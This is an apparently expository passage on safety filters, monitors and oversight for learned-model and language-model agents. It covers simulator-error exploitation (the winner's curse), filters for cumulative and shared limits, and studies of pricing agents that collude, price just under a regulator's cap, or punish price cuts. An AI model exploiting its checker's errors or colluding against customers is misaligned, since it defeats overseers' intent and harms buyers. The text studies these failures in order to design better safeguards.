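A wider margin doesn't always make the system safer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compares several learned filters that switch to a backup controller when they predict danger. The violation rate was 46% without a filter. One filter cut it to 2%, but the filter with the widest margin cut it only to 22% because it switched to the backup controller too often. An operator who widens a margin should retest the whole system, including the fallback.

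### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The filter should log its prediction for every action it releases so that someone can compare the prediction with the outcome. The tariff company can do this before the annual accounts are ready. If sales keep running 1% above the forecast, the elasticity is probably wrong. If sales are spread evenly over the year, going back to £10 within about ten months keeps annual revenue under the cap. But a mild or cold month can easily move sales by more than 1%, so the company may need much of that time to be confident that something is wrong.

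An automatic alarm involves a similar trade-off between speed and certainty. Addington tested one on public data about engine wear and machine vibration. The alarm sounded when a simple model's error passed a threshold. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest raised the share of alarms that were genuine from 41% to 89%, but cut the share of real changes caught from 96% to 63%.

Chen and colleagues warn that alarms of this kind can come late, since the error grows only after the system has changed. Engineers can also watch for unusual inputs, which may show up earlier. Neither kind of alarm proves that the model has become too inaccurate for its purpose, so engineers still have to check. If the model needs updating, one safe procedure is to keep the old version in use while updating a copy, and switch over only after the copy has passed tests on new data.

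Comparing logged predictions with outcomes can reveal actions that the filter wrongly accepted, but not those it wrongly blocked, because a blocked action has no outcome to observe. A filter with too wide a margin could block good tariffs for years without producing any evidence that it was wrong.

### Why agents find the simulator's mistakes

The errors described so far don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. But an agent that uses the simulator to search for good actions will tend to pick ones that the simulator's errors make look better than they are.

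A tariff that would really bring in £103.05 million is £1.05 million over the cap. If the twin's errors on such tariffs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of £1.05 million, the filter has a 16% chance of releasing the tariff, because the prediction must be at least one standard deviation too low. When the filter does release such tariffs, the predictions are too low by an average of about 1.53 standard deviations, or £1.6 million. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same average, in standard deviations, for the equivalent case of changes that a language model proposes to itself.

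As with retries, more attempts make a false acceptance more likely. If the agent tries ten such tariffs in the twin and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The chance is probably lower in practice because all ten predictions use the same elasticity. However, an agent trained inside the twin may have tried thousands of actions. Researchers call this effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), it can occur even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

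Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how much this weakens a conformal margin. They trained fast models to replace detailed simulations, including one of a water network that must maintain a minimum pressure. They set the margins to cover the model's error on about 90% of randomly chosen inputs. An optimizer then searched for the cheapest decision that the model and margin would accept. In the worst case, the margin covered the error on only 17% of the decisions the optimizer returned.

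An example from the paper's proof shows how this can happen. A decision consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1, and the true limit is $u + v \le 1$. The learned model omits $u$ and checks only that $v \le 1$, so its error is equal to $u$. For random decisions, a margin of 0.9 is at least as large as the error 90% of the time. With this margin, the filter accepts any decision in which $v$ is at most 0.1. An optimizer set to make both numbers as large as possible will always select $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, which add up to 1.1 and break the limit. Raising the margin to 0.99 only changes the selection to $u = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, which still breaks the limit.

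Software that tries to recognize bad predictions can have the same problem. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied optimizers and AI agents that design aircraft wings. A learned model scores a wing in about a second, while the detailed airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-hours and often fails to produce a result. The learned model frequently gave high scores to the kinds of wing on which the detailed simulation was unreliable.

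Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these failures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data but 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that optimizers had proposed. Some did worse than guessing on these designs, which mattered most. The study shows where predictions become unreliable rather than how often a design is unsafe, because a wing whose simulation failed might still fly.

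Better average accuracy may not solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), several retrained copies of a walking robot's simulator all predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original, yet most produced worse decision rules. The rules that failed strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a rule that worked. They may have exploited the simulator's errors, but that is only one possible explanation, and the researchers say they do not know why the more accurate copies did worse.

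The effect is not always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual results on a simulated balancing task. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planning methods did worse than the model predicted, by similar amounts. The gap was no larger for a method that follows the model's gradients than for random sampling, though following gradients might be expected to exploit the model's errors more. How much an agent gains from a simulator's mistakes seems to depend on how accurate the simulator is in the situations the agent seeks out.

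One defence is to keep the agent away from situations the simulator has little information about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes MOReL, a training method that moves the simulation into a state it cannot leave whenever the agent enters such a situation. This removes the agent's incentive to do so, but it also rules out good actions that are unusual.

Another remedy is to retrain the simulator on what happens when the agent acts in the real world. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) does this for an agent that plays a computer game, and finds that it corrects the simulator in the situations the agent reaches. A utility can't keep breaching its revenue cap to collect training data the way a game-playing agent can keep losing matches, so it would have to start with small price changes and gradually extend the range.

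Thind and colleagues instead set the margin by testing the optimizer's decisions. They give the optimizer many sample problems, such as ones with different prices or demands, and check each decision in the detailed simulation. They approve a margin only if few enough of those decisions break the true limit. On new problems, every approved margin they checked kept the failure rate within its target. These tests treat the detailed simulation as the truth, so the method doesn't protect against errors in it. The guarantee also applies only to the optimizer and the mix of problems used to set the margin, so a company that retrains its agent or updates its twin has to repeat the procedure.

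## Limits that are breached by many actions together

In a hypothetical example, a plant may emit up to 90 tonnes of a pollutant in each 30-day period. It emits 4 tonnes a day at full output and at least 1.5 tonnes a day at any time, because its furnace has to stay hot. An agent chooses the output every morning and earns more reward for producing more. The filter keeps a running total of emissions, simulates one day ahead and allows any output level that would keep the total at or below 90 tonnes.

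The agent proposes full output every day. The filter passes every proposal through day 22, when the total reaches 88 tonnes. On day 23, full output would bring the total to 92 tonnes, so the filter vetoes it and the plant falls back to its minimum, which brings the total to 89.5 tonnes. On day 24, even the minimum brings the total to 91 tonnes, which breaks the limit. By the end of the period, the plant will have emitted 100 tonnes.

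Model error played no part in this, because the simulator predicted every day exactly. If the plant runs at full output for $d$ days and at its minimum for the rest, it complies only if

$$4d + 1.5\,(30 - d) \le 90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \le 18.$$

Full output therefore has to stop after day 18, when the total is only 72 tonnes, but the filter kept allowing it for another four days.

### Leaving a way to comply

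A filter can prevent this by releasing an action only if the resulting state leaves at least one permitted course of action to the end of the period. For the plant, an engineer can work out the condition backwards. The total after day 30 can be at most 90 tonnes. Day 30 adds at least 1.5 tonnes, so the total after day 29 can be at most 88.5, and the total after day 28 at most 87. With $E_t$ for the total after day $t$, the condition is

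$$E_t \le 90 - 1.5\,(30 - t).$$

This gives 72 tonnes for day 18. A filter that checks against this rising ceiling instead of the flat 90 tonnes needs to look only one day ahead, using one line of arithmetic. The plant would need a simulator if its minimum depended on other factors, for example if cold weather raised it or restarting a furnace caused a burst of emissions.

The ceiling keeps compliance possible, but it doesn't make the agent plan well. The agent can still spend 18 days at full output and 12 at the minimum, even if 3 tonnes a day throughout would suit the customers better. That schedule also leaves no slack after day 18, so a one-tonne leak on day 25 would breach the limit.

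The tank described earlier had the same problem. At 4.7 metres it was within its limit but too full for the valve to close in time. To avoid such states, engineers look for a control invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set.

A limit's wording can determine whether the limit itself defines such a set. Suppose the permit allows 90 tonnes in any 30 consecutive days, and the plant has already run for 30 days within that limit. Each morning the oldest day drops out of the total, and the plant can always emit the same amount today as it did on that day without raising the total. The simple one-day check is therefore enough. With a fixed period, no day drops out until the period ends.

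Spending limits work like the fixed period. For language-model agents that pay for tools and computing, *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) treats the remaining budget as part of the state and updates it after every action. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent no reward for any answer if the total cost of its actions exceeds the budget. A filter also needs an estimate of how much money to reserve for finishing the job. The agent's own estimate is unreliable, since *BAGEN* (2026) reports that point estimates by such agents are systematically optimistic and change between turns.

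The running total also has to carry over between conversations. If an agent may refund £500 a day but the total resets with each new conversation, it can refund up to £500 in every conversation, however many it has that day.

### A test with a shopping cart

Pandya and colleagues tested a problem of this kind on a simulated shopping site. The agent starts with an overfull cart and has to bring the total under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. In one example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47.

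Each removal lowered the total, so a check that tested only whether the cart was getting closer to the budget would have passed all three. But the third removal made the budget unreachable. With two removals left, the lowest total the agent could reach was $50.99, by removing the items at $209.99 and $101.99 and keeping those at $34.00 and $16.99. The agent checked out at $118.98.

The team trained its guard on the outcomes of whole sequences of actions. When the guard chose which items to remove itself, it met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model with no special training for the task, also met it from seven, and the Llama-3.1-8B agent met it from five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but the example shows that the decisive mistake can come early.

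The guard reached the goal in 77% of simulated drives, compared with 85% for a version that was given the car's exact position. Its weak point was predicting whether it could recover, and it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery controller failed. A permitted course from the current state doesn't help if the fallback can't follow it, so the filter should test recovery with the fallback that will actually run.

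### Backup plans and terminal sets

The engineer could work backwards for the plant because its period ends after 30 days. Many systems run indefinitely, and a filter can't simulate forever, so the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, described in the first section, plans only $N$ steps ahead. Its plan, called the backup plan, leads to a terminal safe set, which is a set of states where a known controller can take over.

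The filter must also be able to find a plan at every later step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. Suppose the current plan has 20 steps and ends in the terminal set. After the system takes the first step, the remaining 19 still lead there, so the system can follow them even if no new 20-step plan exists. If the filter never finds another full-length plan, the system reaches the terminal set after 20 steps and the known controller takes over.

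This argument assumes an exact model. When the model comes from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger's guarantee has further conditions:

- The operator must know a terminal set and a controller that really does keep the system safe from there.
- The model's error must stay below a bound, with a chosen probability, for as long as the system runs.
- The system must respond well enough to control that it can return to the plan after a small deviation.
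- A valid plan must exist when the filter starts work.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the plant's operator installs a filter after 19 days at full output, it is too late for any filter to prevent a breach, because the total is already 76 tonnes and the remaining 11 days will add at least 16.5.

The error bound is harder to establish because it has to hold in situations the system has not yet encountered. The theorem shows that for any chosen margin, some amount of model error is small enough, but not that a particular model is that accurate. In their pendulum demonstration, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margin by running simulations.

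When a state has no valid plan, their later recovery procedure, mentioned in the first section, allows temporary breaches while steering the system back to a state that has one. This can work for a temperature, which can come down again, but not for the plant's total emissions, which can't fall before the period ends.

Schoellig and colleagues describe a simpler variant called model predictive shielding. It simulates one fixed backup controller, starting from the state the proposed action would lead to, and blocks the action if the backup can't keep the system within its limits. For the plant, the backup is to run at minimum output until day 30, and a single rollout gives the right answer. In other systems, the fixed backup may not be the best response, and the filter will then block some actions that would have been safe if followed by a better plan.

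Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker kind of limit, which applies to the expected total. An agent that emits 80 tonnes in half of all periods and 100 in the other half has an expected total of 90 tonnes per period. It satisfies a limit on the expected total but exceeds the permit half the time.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose the plant's filter keeps the flat 90-tonne limit but simulates seven days, starting with today. It allows full output today if running at the minimum for the next six days would keep the total within 90 tonnes. Full output continues through day 20, when the total is 80 tonnes. On day 21, the simulation shows that even minimum output leads to a breach on day 27. The longer horizon reduces the final total from 100 tonnes to 95, but the warning comes after the breach has become unavoidable.

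A short horizon also excludes other kinds of delayed harm. For example, an agent might save money by putting off cleaning a heat exchanger that will run normally for another three weeks, and a one-week rollout would show only the saving.

A longer horizon takes more computing because the predictive safety filter solves an optimization problem with one stage for each step. For nonlinear systems the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can miss a valid plan. An alternative is to work out all the safe states in advance, as the engineer did with the plant's ceiling, so each check takes almost no time. But the standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, does this on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

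Prediction errors also accumulate over a long horizon. If the furnace at its minimum emits 1.6 tonnes a day, 0.1 tonnes more than predicted, the error adds up to 1.2 tonnes over the last 12 days. A plant that stops full output after day 18 would then end the period at 91.2 tonnes. An operator who isn't sure of the predicted rate would have to stop full output after day 17.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's margins grow with the number of steps for the same reason. With their pendulum settings and 20-step plans, the filter tightens the limits by 2% for the state one step ahead and by about 36% for the state 19 steps ahead. By the same formula, the tightening would exceed 100% at 58 steps, so no plan of that length could pass.

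A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If the operator knows only a small one, the plan needs enough steps to reach it, or the filter will block safe actions. A one-day horizon is enough for the plant because its ceiling describes every recoverable state exactly.

### Several agents under one limit

Actions by different agents can also add up to a breach. Suppose two such plants are each run by their own agent, and a local rule limits their combined emissions to 6 tonnes a day. Each plant's filter calculates total emissions as if the other plant were at its minimum. If both agents propose full output, each filter predicts 5.5 tonnes (4 from its own plant and 1.5 from the other) and allows the action, so the plants emit 8 tonnes in total.

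Each filter could instead assume that the other plant is emitting as much as it might. If that is 4 tonnes, each plant may emit only 2, so the limit holds but the two plants together never use more than 4 of their 6 tonnes. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If a check permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must choose 0, even if the best result is for one of them to choose 1.

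The operator can do better by reserving a share of the limit for each plant, such as 3 tonnes. The filters then don't need to communicate, and neither plant can cause a breach while the other keeps to its share. However, neither can run at full output, even on days when the other is at its minimum. The operator can solve this by changing the shares to 4 and 2 for a day, as long as one share is lowered before the other is raised.

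A joint check makes better use of the limit because one filter tests both proposals together, so it can accept 4 and 2 tonnes as readily as 3 and 3. The filter has to wait for every proposal, and it needs a rule for deciding whose action to veto if a combination fails. Searching for a better combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten agents with five options each have nearly 10 million possibilities. A joint check also requires a common operator, which the pricing agents of competing firms don't have.

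The third method is to check proposals in sequence. The filter approves 4 tonnes for the first plant, records them as used, and checks the second plant against the remaining 2. This takes one calculation per proposal, but the order determines which plant can run at full output, so the plant with the fastest agent may always get priority. The filter must also hold back the 1.5 tonnes that the second plant can't avoid emitting. It must record each amount when it releases the action, because if it waits for the meter reading, it may approve two proposals against the same 6 tonnes.

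Simple shares don't work for every joint limit. Cruzes gives the example of placing a computing job at a low-carbon data centre that users can reach only over a slow network route. One agent may choose the site for its low emissions and another may choose the best available route to it, yet the service can still be too slow. A joint check could rule out that site in favour of one with slightly higher emissions and a faster connection.

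Adalat and colleagues tested a more flexible form of reserved shares. Each agent must keep a promise about its own behavior, which the other agents' checks rely on. Before the agents start, software confirms that the promises together guarantee that the shared limit holds and that the agents can always keep them. The agents then don't need to communicate about safety while they work.

In one simulated task, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third goes through to a goal. The third agent must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An independent check has to allow for the other two walking off, so it keeps the third agent out of the doorways. If the other two commit to staying until the third arrives, the check can let it through.

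In three of the study's six simulated tasks, no set of independent checks could enforce the shared limit. In the other three, independent checks could enforce it, but the promises led to higher rewards and brought the team's performance close to that of centrally controlled agents. The tasks involved only two or three agents, and the guarantee requires a simplified model that captures everything relevant to the limit. Finding suitable promises also took a lot of searching. For a line of cars that had to keep safe distances, the software tried 12,001 sets of promises and certified 22.

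According to Adalat and colleagues, earlier work by Brorholt and colleagues puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each one rely only on guarantees from the agents before it. This is simpler to verify, but it rules out arrangements in which two agents depend on each other.

Training agents to respect a shared limit, without a check that blocks actions, does not guarantee that they will stay within it. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), three simulated agents must push a package to a goal without letting it touch any obstacles. The paper's training method, which attributes violations to individual agents, succeeded in 35.6% of runs with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. These were the best results of any method tested. A run also counts as a failure if the package never arrives, so these figures do not show how often the agents breached the limit.

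Testing each agent separately isn't enough. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that some pairs of agents never request a forbidden action when each runs alone, whatever its input, but do so once they can exchange messages. A release test should therefore run the agents together, with the same means of communication they will have when live. All their live actions should then pass through filters that share one record of how much of the limit the agents have used.

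## Limits that depend on how customers, competitors and the agent respond

The elasticity in the tariff twin summarizes how customers responded to past prices under past rules, and it can change when the rules do. The equations in a power-flow model, by contrast, hold whatever rules the grid operator adopts. Suppose a shop that has always changed its prices once a year starts changing them every week. Some customers will learn to wait for a cheap week. An elasticity estimated under annual pricing no longer describes how these customers behave, and collecting more data from the old years won't correct it.

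Competitors respond as well. A seller that cuts its price by 5% wins customers from a rival only if the rival doesn't cut its own price. If another agent sets the rival's prices, the simulator has to predict that agent's decisions too.

### Building a twin of a market

The simplest market twins use hand-written behavioral rules. Mounfield and Stoimenova (2023), in *Digital twins and virtual testing of regulatory remedies*, describe one with five online platforms, a regulator and a population of consumers. Each consumer chooses a platform by giving 60% weight to its popularity and 40% to a personal factor. When a platform's market share reaches 40%, the regulator makes it open its service to users of other platforms.

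In their simulations, new platforms gained share much more slowly when this duty took effect gradually. When it applied only to the dominant platform, another could quickly become dominant in its place. But they add that the results would probably differ drastically if consumers chose by features instead of popularity. The post gives no source for the 60:40 split, and its authors founded a company that builds such twins, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence of what would happen in a real market.

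A more detailed twin represents a short-video service such as TikTok. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, argue that live experiments on such services are often inconclusive because other parts of the product change at the same time. Creators also adapt. If the platform starts recommending longer videos, they make longer videos, so data from before the change no longer describes the videos available to users.

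The twin consists of four linked simulators, for users, videos, the platform's rules and the interactions between users and videos. Each user has fixed traits and a list of 50 numbers representing current tastes. When the platform shows a video, the simulator first checks whether the opening is strong enough to stop the user from swiping away. If it is, the simulator compares the user's tastes with the video's features to get an expected watch time, adds random variation, and then randomly determines whether the user likes, shares or comments. The outcome changes the user's tastes and the video's popularity, and both affect what the platform shows next.

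To test a new recommendation rule, an analyst changes only that rule in the simulated world. A platform could use this to check whether the rule would breach a limit on, for example, the share of views that goes to its largest creators. Language models can optionally invent user profiles, write captions, plan a creator's campaign or predict trends, while formulas produce the individual encounters. This keeps the cost down, but a formula can leave out ways in which people adapt. The simulated world allows 48 types of action, so a simulated creator can't respond to a new rule in a way that isn't on the list.

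### How accurate simulated customers are

Language models that simulate customers should give answers that match those of real people. *Posterior Twins* (Das, 2026) compares nine systems on 226 questions from a benchmark built on about 210 studies of human decisions. Das works for Twinning Labs, which sells four of the nine systems, so the comparison is not independent.

One score measures how close a system comes to the most common human answer. If $\hat s$ is the system's most common answer, $s^*$ the most common human one, and the scale runs from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, the accuracy is

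$$1 - \frac{|\hat s - s^*|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.770, and the vendor's systems scored between 0.705 and 0.750. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 0.75 on a five-point scale means missing by a whole point on average. A program that always chose the middle of such a scale would score 0.70 if the most common human answers were spread evenly over it. The results table doesn't include a baseline like this.

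The second score measures how far the simulated spread of answers is from the human spread, so lower is better. One of the vendor's systems scored 1.16, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 2.59. But that vendor system was the worst of the nine at finding the most common answer. For a limit on revenue or complaints, the spread often matters more than the most common answer, because a twin may correctly predict that most customers will accept a price rise and still be wrong about whether 5% or 30% will leave.

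Das gives no confidence intervals, and the comparison is hard to repeat because the company keeps the details of its systems secret. The benchmark's questions come from research studies, whereas a company's customers see its prices month after month and adjust to them. A good score on the benchmark would not show how well a model predicts that adjustment.

### A price cap in a market with two sellers

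Many experiments on pricing agents use the same small artificial market, in which customers follow a known formula and only the sellers' behavior is uncertain. Each seller pays $1 per unit and sets a price every period. Seller $i$'s share of the potential customers is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + \sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

where $p_i$ is its price and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing. If each of two sellers chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge $1.47. This is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92.

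*Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested how language-model agents respond to a price cap in a repeated market with two sellers. It tried three kinds of intervention: logging prices without acting on them, giving the agent one chance to revise its price, and a hard veto.

The best intervention depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and the chance to revise brought DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three interventions, pricing just under the cap. The abstract reports effects of -0.89 for the veto and -0.46 for revision on an index of above-competitive pricing, but it is unclear whether they apply to GPT-5.4 mini alone or to all three models. The abstract also doesn't give the number of runs, so the ranking of interventions is uncertain.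 The GPT-5.4 mini result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a working veto is enough to make prices competitive.

In that case the filter enforced the cap it was given, but the regulator presumably wanted customers to pay roughly what they would pay if the sellers competed. Suppose the cap in the standard market is $1.80. Each seller earns about $22.30 per 100 potential customers at the competitive price, about $33.70 at the monopoly price, and $32.70 at the cap. Two sellers at the cap therefore collect about 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, without the filter vetoing any action. With a cap of $1.60, they would still collect 43% of it. To set the cap at the competitive price of $1.47, the regulator would need to know the sellers' costs and the demand formula, neither of which is given in a real market.

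A cap can also make matters worse by giving both sellers the same target. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that small pricing models often copy a number they are shown. When the prompt included the line "Reference price: 1.34", 12 of the 19 trained agents they tested charged that price instead of the one they had learned. That number was below the competitive price, so copying it lowered prices. Copying a cap from the prompt might raise them, but the study did not test this. The operator can leave the cap out of the prompt, but an agent can work it out from enough vetoes.

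### High prices that break no rule

The agents can reach high prices without a cap. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported that pricing agents with innocuous-looking instructions quickly settled above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats part of the experiment and describes its design. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, in 21 runs with each of two prompts. They saw both sellers' past prices but could not communicate. Both prompts told them to maximize long-run profit. The first added that they should not undermine profitability, and the second that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, and higher under the first, where some runs went above the monopoly price.

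Each of these prices would be legal on its own, so a filter that checks only one seller's price wouldn't block any of them. Competitors also can't use a joint filter like the one for the two plants, because a service that approved rivals' prices together would itself let them coordinate.

Fish and colleagues suggest that agents keep prices high to avoid a price war. Prices were higher when they rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and reran the market from that point. They also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the agents punished price cuts.

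Tran and Yu dispute the second piece of evidence. In the standard market, even a seller that maximizes only its current profit matches 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so prices move together without any punishment. They propose a direct test that copies a running market, forces one seller to cut its price by 10% in the copy, and compares what the other seller does in the two versions. In a cartel, the other seller should respond more strongly than one that maximizes only its current profit, and the cut should lose money.

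Most of the untrained models did not show this pattern. GPT-5.2 did, matching price cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Other models had high prices for more ordinary reasons. Several priced closer to or further from the competitive level when the currency unit changed by a factor of ten, which should not affect a seller that understands its market.

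The test also distinguished between agents whose prices looked identical. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One group trained against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and learned to keep prices high but not to respond to a cut. Another group trained against a rival that kept undercutting, and learned to match the cuts. When agents from either group met copies of themselves, they could settle on prices at twice their cost and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% cut was profitable in the first group but lost money in four of the second group's nine training runs. The agents in those four runs were therefore enforcing a cartel, although they had not been trained to form one.

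The remedy depends on why prices are high. If they come from habit, one seller that undercuts the others can profit and bring the average price down. If the agents punish price cuts, that seller will lose money and probably stop.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Ordinary learning algorithms usually end up pricing near cost in this market. They did so in 20 of 21 pairings, excluding those with one algorithm that often kept prices high. But language-model agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against their own copies. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to draw from every 25 periods,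 moved towards the competitive level. So a company could shift an agent from one pricing pattern to the other by changing what it sees and how it sets prices, without changing the model.

Mixing the two kinds of agent did not reliably restore competition. In some markets, one agent repeatedly returned to the highest allowed price, while the other learned to price profitably below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales. Both kept prices above cost, using the highest allowed price as their reference point.

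### How fragile the coordination is

High prices last only if undercutting doesn't pay. Suppose two sellers in the standard market both charge $1.80. If one drops to about $1.61, its profit for that period rises from $32.70 to $36.40 per 100 potential customers, a gain of $3.70. If the other notices and both go back to $1.47 for good, each earns $10.40 less per period than before the cut. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the rival notices, and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar earned next period. Undercutting doesn't pay if

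$$\delta \ge \frac{3.7}{3.7 + 10.4\,\rho}.$$

If a rival notices every price cut, high prices are stable for any seller with $\delta$ of at least 0.26. The minimum rises to 0.78 if the rival notices one cut in ten, and to 0.97 if it notices one in a hundred. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this type to predict that coordination should weaken when one seller is impatient or can't see its rival's prices.

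They tested the prediction with agents built on an open DeepSeek model, in ten runs per condition. Two identical patient agents settled 22% above the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was told to consider only current profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices. Pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm also kept prices low, at 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. The larger model set a high price early on and the smaller one learned to follow, which left prices 21% above the competitive level.

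Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but these figures understate the overpricing. All three use a benchmark of $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among more sellers should push prices lower. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, and the agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. The figure for five sellers is also based on the lowest price in the market, because those runs never settled.

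Three sellers charged $2.00 on average, exactly what a monopolist that owned all three would charge. But $2.00 is also a round number and twice the cost, and Tran and Yu's trained agents tended to choose it too. We can't tell from the price alone whether the sellers had found the monopoly price or just a convenient number.

Coordination was also harder to break with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In five runs per condition, two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Making one impatient reduced this to 36%, and hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced it to 42%. With either change, customers would still pay more than they did with the identical DeepSeek agents. By the standard formula, the two patient agents' average price of $2.31 is above the level that would maximize their combined profit. It earns them only about 7% more than competing would, because so many customers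 stop buying.

So differences between agents do tend to lower prices, but they are not a safeguard a regulator can count on.

### Which remedies lowered prices

Garra compared three interventions, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges. The agents weren't told about this and saw only their reduced profits. The third added another seller whose prices varied randomly around $1.47. In the table, an index of 0 means the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price.

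| Intervention | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | -0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Seven runs with one model are enough to suggest a ranking but not to establish the size of the effects. Part of the last drop is ordinary competition, because the third seller also takes customers. Garra compares that result with a lower competitive price, $1.38, to allow for the extra seller.

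Changing the prompt was simpler than adding the warning or the damages, and it had a larger effect. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting and no regulator, the index was -0.17. A company that wants its agent to compete can tell it that lower prices sell more, but the company may prefer the prompt that earns it more money.

Direct instructions not to collude had very different effects on different models. When Keppo and colleagues gave one to GPT-5-mini, the price charged by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues found in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that such prompts either made little difference to agents based on DeepSeek-R1 or raised prices to near the monopoly level. Anyone who relies on such an instruction therefore has to test it on the model they use.

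Regulators can also restrict what sellers know about each other. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on hidden prices with the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information sharing between competitors. This restriction is easier to apply to private data than to shop prices, which anyone can look up.

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a behavioral certification before they make market decisions, though they concede that an adequate one will be difficult to design. The forced price cut would be a reasonable part of that certification. Before release, a company could run its agent in a simulated market against a copy of itself, since a competitor may well buy the same model, and against a seller that undercuts it. The company would measure how far above the competitive level prices settle, then force price cuts of several sizes and check whether each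 is profitable. Several sizes are needed because Tran and Yu's price-matching agents made 20% cuts unprofitable but not cuts of up to 5%.

Such a certificate would have to cover the whole set-up, including the prompt, the price history the agent sees and how often it sets a price. Bichler and colleagues' agents switched from high prices to competitive ones when the price history and the way they set prices changed, so an update to either calls for a new test even if the model stays the same.

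## How simulation compares with other checks in a controlled experiment

Most of the experiments described so far compare one kind of filter with no filter. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested five kinds of check with the same language-model operator, plant and faults.

The plant exists only in a simulator. Its reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. Eight automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and levels at target values. Eleven interlocks override the controllers when a measurement reaches a dangerous value, and six of the interlocks shut down the whole plant. The agent can't bypass an interlock, but it can change a controller's target, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, switch on auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.

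Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a biased pressure sensor or a leak. With no agent, 18 of them end in a plant stop. A stop usually means that an interlock worked as intended, so the experiment measures how well a check helps keep the plant running and provides little evidence about accidents. Vyas and Mercangöz also report savings in dollars, but they charge a fixed $20,000 for every stop. These charges make up about 90% of the loss without an agent, so the savings mostly reflect the number of stops avoided.

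### What each check requires

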